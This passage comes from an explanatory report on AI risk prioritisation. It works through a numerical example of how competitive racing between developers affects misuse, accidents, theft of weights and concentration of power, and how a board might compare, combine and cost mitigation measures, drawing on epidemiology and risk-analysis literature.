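Racing's second place also depends on the 0.7 probability of intense racing. If that probability is p, racing contributes 0.13p, because the totals for intense and mild racing differ by 0.13. Racing overtakes misuse if p is above about 0.86 and falls behind accidents if p is below about 0.57. Two assessors who disagree only about the current intensity of the race could easily rank racing differently.

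### What the board can buy

Nobody is offering to abolish misuse or the race, so neither 0.102 nor 0.091 is the value of anything the board could pay for. Suppose one programme would halve the probability of misuse at either level of racing. It would save 0.051 units. Suppose also that some diplomats think they can cut the chance of intense racing from 0.7 to 0.5. That would save

(0.7 − 0.5) × 0.13 = 0.026

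The misuse programme is about twice as good. To do better, the diplomats would have to reduce the chance of intense racing by more than 0.051 / 0.13 = 0.39, from 70% to below 31%. If their work either made the race mild or changed nothing, it would need at least a 56% chance of success.

Epidemiologists measure partial changes of this kind with the "potential impact fraction", the proportion by which an intervention would reduce a disease. An attributable fraction is the special case in which the intervention removes the cause entirely. *Methodologies used to estimate tobacco-attributable mortality* describes the Prevent model, developed in the Netherlands in 1988, which uses the potential impact fraction and allows one risk factor to affect several diseases and one disease to have several risk factors.

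The diplomats' potential impact fraction for accidents is 15%, because the probability would fall from 0.082 to 0.070. It is 12% for misuse, 8% for theft and −7% for concentration of power. These percentages apply to different starting probabilities, so the assessor has to convert them back into units of harm before adding them: 0.012 + 0.012 + 0.006 − 0.004 = 0.026.

The case for diplomacy is weaker if some of the difference between the two columns isn't causal. For example, careless developers may both race harder and have more accidents. If only half of the 0.13 were causal, even a guarantee of mild racing would save 0.046 units, less than the misuse programme would. Guaranteeing mild racing beats halving misuse only if more than 56% of the difference is causal.

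### When two measures overlap

A guarantee of mild racing would save 0.091 units and the misuse programme 0.051, which add up to 0.142. Doing both would save only 0.121, because mild racing already lowers the probability of misuse to 0.06, and halving that saves 0.03 instead of 0.051.

*Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) gives the same calculation for two measures against an infection. If each measure alone prevents a fraction ε of risky contacts, and φ is the fraction that either one would prevent without the other, then together they prevent 2ε − φ. Here the two reductions differ in size, but the overlap is still subtracted once: 0.091 + 0.051 − 0.021 = 0.121. The overlap of 0.021 is half of the 0.042 units of misuse that racing causes.

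Overlap can also change which measures belong together. Suppose the board could halve any one of the four hazards:

| Hazard to halve | Saving as things stand | Saving if racing is certain to be mild |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.051 | 0.030 |
| Accident | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| Theft of weights | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| Concentration of power | 0.028 | 0.035 |

Halving concentration of power is the least valuable of the four measures by itself, but the best to combine with a guarantee of mild racing. That pair would save 0.126 units, compared with 0.121 for mild racing combined with the misuse programme. A board that ranked all five options separately and bought the top two would choose the wrong pair.

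Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, made a general case against funding measures from the top of a priority list until the money runs out. When the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated, this method fails to maximise the reduction in risk. Cox recommended choosing measures together as a portfolio, as an investor does with shares. In this example, the ranking fails even for a board that cares only about the average result, because one measure changes the value of another.

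The overlap is easy to calculate here because the programme halves misuse at both levels of racing. In practice the assessor may not know how two measures combine. The researchers behind *The Effect of Tobacco Control Measures*, a model of heart attacks and strokes in India, had this problem because no study had established whether different policies would stop the same people from using tobacco. They tried three rules:

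- The combined effect is only as large as the larger of the two effects.
- Each policy removes its usual percentage of whatever risk the other leaves.
- Each policy becomes 25% more effective when combined with the other.

A guarantee of mild racing cuts misuse by 41%, and the programme cuts it by 50%. Together they would save 0.100 units across all four hazards under the first rule, 0.121 under the second and 0.132 under the third. A board that would buy both to save 0.100 units doesn't need to settle which rule is right.

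The second rule can be badly wrong when one measure acts on the path between the race and a hazard. Suppose regulators could impose a testing requirement that held the probability of an accident at 0.04 however intense the race. This would save 0.042 units, the same amount that keeping the race mild would save by reducing accidents. Each measure alone cuts the probability by 51%, so applying the second rule gives a combined cut of 76%, to about 0.02. But the actual probability would still be 0.04, because both measures prevent the same accidents.

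The Global Burden of Disease study uses the second rule for risk factors that act independently. *Interventions to prevent alcohol use*, a review of economic evaluations, describes an Australian study that likewise assumed independence for six factors, including smoking, alcohol and physical inactivity. An assessor who assumed independence for mild racing and the testing rule would credit the pair with preventing accidents that neither would prevent.

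### A hazard that grows when racing eases

Concentration of power is the only hazard in the example that becomes more likely when racing is mild. This might be because an agreement to slow down protects whichever developer is ahead, or because a government eases the race by licensing only one or two companies.

If the probability of concentrated power under mild racing were 0.20 instead of 0.07, the total would be 0.35, the same as under intense racing. Easing the race would then do no good, because the reduction in harm from accidents, misuse and thefts would be offset by an equal increase in harm from concentrated power.

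Intense racing could instead make concentration of power more likely. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it isn't obvious the winner of a race would gain a decisive advantage over the losers, and that cooperation between states is a way to stop an adversary from gaining one. If the two probabilities for concentration of power were swapped, to 0.07 under intense racing and 0.05 under mild racing, the race would account for 0.119 units and rank first.

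The assumption that all four hazards are equally severe matters for the same reason. Many people would consider a permanent dictatorship worse than a serious accident. If extreme concentration of power did four times as much harm as each of the others, a guarantee of mild racing would save 0.049 units, slightly less than halving misuse would. If it did 7.5 times as much harm, the guarantee would save nothing.

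Similarly, stilts protect a house from floods but make it more vulnerable to earthquakes, so whether engineers should use them depends on which hazard is worse in that district. How an agreement on AI affects the concentration of power depends on its form. A rule that every developer must test for longer might ease the race without reducing the number of developers, whereas a licensing scheme could ease the race and also reduce that number. Since "mild racing" can come about in more than one way, the assessor should estimate the concentration of power separately for each policy.

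### How much the shared cause matters for bad luck

The shared cause barely raises the probability of several catastrophes happening at once in this example, unlike in the section on nuclear plants, where pressure made the three AI safeguards much more likely to fail together.

If the hazards are independent at any given level of racing, the chance that none of them happens is 0.90 × 0.88 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.692 under intense racing and 0.96 × 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.797 under mild racing. The average, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, is 0.724.

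| | With racing as a shared cause | If the four hazards were independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe | 27.6% | 27.7% |
| Two or more catastrophes | 3.3% | 3.2% |

The two columns are close because racing changes each probability by only a few percentage points, and the probability of concentration of power moves in the opposite direction from the other three. An insurer that covered all four risks could almost ignore the shared cause. The shared cause matters to the board because it affects the value of each measure.

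The result would change if one catastrophe could set off another, for example if thieves used stolen weights in a major attack. The example leaves out such links, and an assessor who expected this one would have to add an arrow from theft to misuse.

### Cost and delay

The comparison so far has ignored cost. Suppose halving misuse costs $200 million and the diplomats need $50 million. The misuse programme then saves about 0.026 units per $100 million and the diplomats save 0.052, which makes the diplomats twice as good per dollar.

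With $250 million, the board can afford both, which would save 0.071 units. With $200 million, the best choice depends on whether the misuse programme has to be bought whole. If it does, the board should buy it rather than fund the diplomats, because 0.051 is more than 0.026. If the board could buy three quarters of the programme for three quarters of the effect, the best plan would be to fund the diplomats and spend the remaining $150 million on misuse, which would save about 0.060.

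Most boards can't make the race milder, however much they spend. A government might be able to, but it could need political effort more than money, to get rivals to agree and to check that they comply. That effort is much harder to put in a table than a sum of money.

Upstream measures also tend to be slow. Suppose the hazards are spread evenly over the five years, the misuse programme works at once, and the diplomats need two years to have an effect. Only three fifths of that effect then falls within the period, so cutting the chance of intense racing from 0.7 to 0.5 saves 0.016 units instead of 0.026. To match the misuse programme, the diplomats would have to cut that chance by 65 percentage points, to 0.05. If they needed more than about 2.2 years, even guaranteeing mild racing would save less than halving misuse.

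A longer horizon favors upstream action. Over five years, halving misuse would save 0.051 units, and a guarantee of mild racing that took effect after two years would save 0.055. If the same yearly risks continued for ten years, the savings would be about 0.10 and 0.15. A board that chooses a short horizon to keep its forecasts reliable therefore also biases the comparison against upstream action.

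### When pressure moves elsewhere

A developer under competitive pressure may respond to a new safety measure by taking more risk elsewhere. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents models of the trade-off between safety and performance, calls this risk compensation. It can happen without competition, but competition often increases it.

Gan calculates the size of this response in the model of three racing labs. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But safer development makes speed less risky, so the labs raise the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

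These percentages come from an illustrative model, but the board can use them as a test. If developers cancelled 30% of the misuse programme's benefit by racing harder, the programme would save 0.036 units instead of 0.051. The diplomats would then have to reduce the chance of intense racing by 27 percentage points, instead of 39, to match the programme. In the table, a 30% loss corresponds to the misuse programme raising the chance of intense racing from 70% to about 85%.

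Pressure can also move from one safeguard to another. If a developer staffed the misuse programme with people from its security team, the probability of theft might rise by 0.03 under intense racing and 0.01 under mild racing. The average rise would be 0.024, so the programme would save only 0.027 units overall, about the same as the diplomats. A manager responsible only for misuse might never look at the row for theft, where the loss would appear.

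Attackers adapt too. Cox (2009), in *Improving Risk‐Based Decision Making for Terrorism Applications*, criticised scoring systems that ignore how threats depend on one another and how a counter-terrorism measure affects other people's risks. A better fence at one naval base may send attackers to another. Likewise, if one developer halves the misuse of its model, some criminals will switch to a rival's, so total misuse will fall by less than half.

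Regulation can shift risk from one company to another along the supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the companies that build general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it to particular uses. Weak safety rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than no rules would. Suitable standards for both groups can improve the product's safety and performance. An assessor who counted the full benefit of a rule for hospitals or banks, and assumed that general-purpose developers would not respond to it, could conclude that the rule reduces risk when it actually increases it.

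### Published methods for measures that act on several risks

Milstein and Homer (2020), in *Which Priorities for Health and Well-Being Stand Out*, did a much larger version of this exercise for public health. They studied 15 threats, including poverty, smoking, violent crime and air pollution, in 39 urban US counties with 58 million people in total. They identified 33 links between threats by running regressions across the counties, and added four more from earlier research. They gave each link a strength and a delay of 1 to 15 years. Then they simulated 12 interventions over 20 years, each cutting one threat by 25%.

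Milstein and Homer found that reducing poverty saved the most years of life in all 39 counties, whether they measured after 5, 10 or 20 years. Increasing social support also ranked near the top for most outcomes. They attribute these high rankings to strong, fast links to many other threats.

The ranking below poverty changed considerably with the time horizon. Cutting air pollution was among the four best ways to save years of life in 29 counties after five years, but in none after ten. Improving young people's education was in the top four in no county after five years, but in 23 after twenty.

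This is a useful model for AI because it ranks interventions on threats at different levels without adding the threats together. But its main result depends on the assumption that a government can cut poverty by a quarter as readily as it can cut smoking by a quarter. Milstein and Homer did not estimate what the interventions would cost, and they note that effective programmes cost anywhere from under $100 to thousands of dollars per person.

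The links are also doubtful. Most are estimated by comparing counties in a single period, and poor counties differ from rich ones in many ways besides income. The cash trials discussed earlier found little or no improvement in physical health, which suggests that some of the links from poverty are set too strong, at least for interventions that work through income.

Applying the same 25% cut to the four hazards again ranks the race second. Cutting the chance of intense racing by a quarter, from 70% to 52.5%, would save 0.023 units, compared with 0.026 for misuse and 0.021 for accidents. Using equal percentages hides the main question, which is whether anyone can cut the chance of intense racing by that much.

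Another method is to survey experts. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 51% to 84% agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would be.

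A table with measures as rows and risks as columns shows when one measure helps with several risks. The experts also chose combinations of measures, which are closer to Cox's portfolios than a ranking is. But the percentages are shares of experts, not reductions in harm. If 90% of experts think one measure would help slightly and 50% think another would help enormously, the second could be the better choice.

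The survey also asked experts to assume that the measures would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. Intense racing could undermine all three conditions by encouraging companies to lobby against the law, rush the work and look for lenient auditors. The answers therefore reflect how well experts expect the measures to work when largely protected from the race. None of the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities acts directly on competition.

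### A procedure for an assessor

An assessor with a few weeks and a panel of experts could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the period and the unit of harm, then define two or more levels of racing by things an outsider could check, such as the time between rival releases. Leave out anything the race is supposed to affect, such as testing time.

2. Ask separately about each hazard whether racing raises it, lowers it or leaves it alone, and by what path. Ask someone who opposes slowing the race to look for hazards that would grow if it slowed.

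3. Ask the experts for the probability of each hazard if someone set racing to each level. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured questioning, checks on how well the experts' probabilities match known outcomes, and an explicit statement of uncertainty. Get a range for every number, including the probability of intense racing.

4. Calculate the weighted averages and compare them with the experts' direct estimates. If the experts say the overall chance of an accident is 15% but their separate answers imply 8.2%, find out why before going any further.

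5. Report the contribution of racing beside the table of hazards, and keep it out of the total.

6. List the measures that somebody could really take. For each, write down the cost, the starting date and the change it would make to every cell of the table, including the probability of intense racing. A measure that changes only one cell deserves suspicion, because people under pressure usually respond.

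7. Value the affordable combinations, recalculating the whole table for each. Where it is unclear how two measures combine, use several rules, as the tobacco researchers did.

8. For each number that the experts dispute, find the value at which the best choice would change. If the whole range lies on one side of that value, the dispute doesn't affect the decision. If the range includes it, that number is where more research would be most useful. In the example, the numbers to investigate first would be how far diplomacy can reduce the chance of intense racing and what a milder race would do to the concentration of power.

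9. Set a date to repeat the exercise, and bring it forward after a serious incident, a new agreement between developers or a large change in what the models can do.
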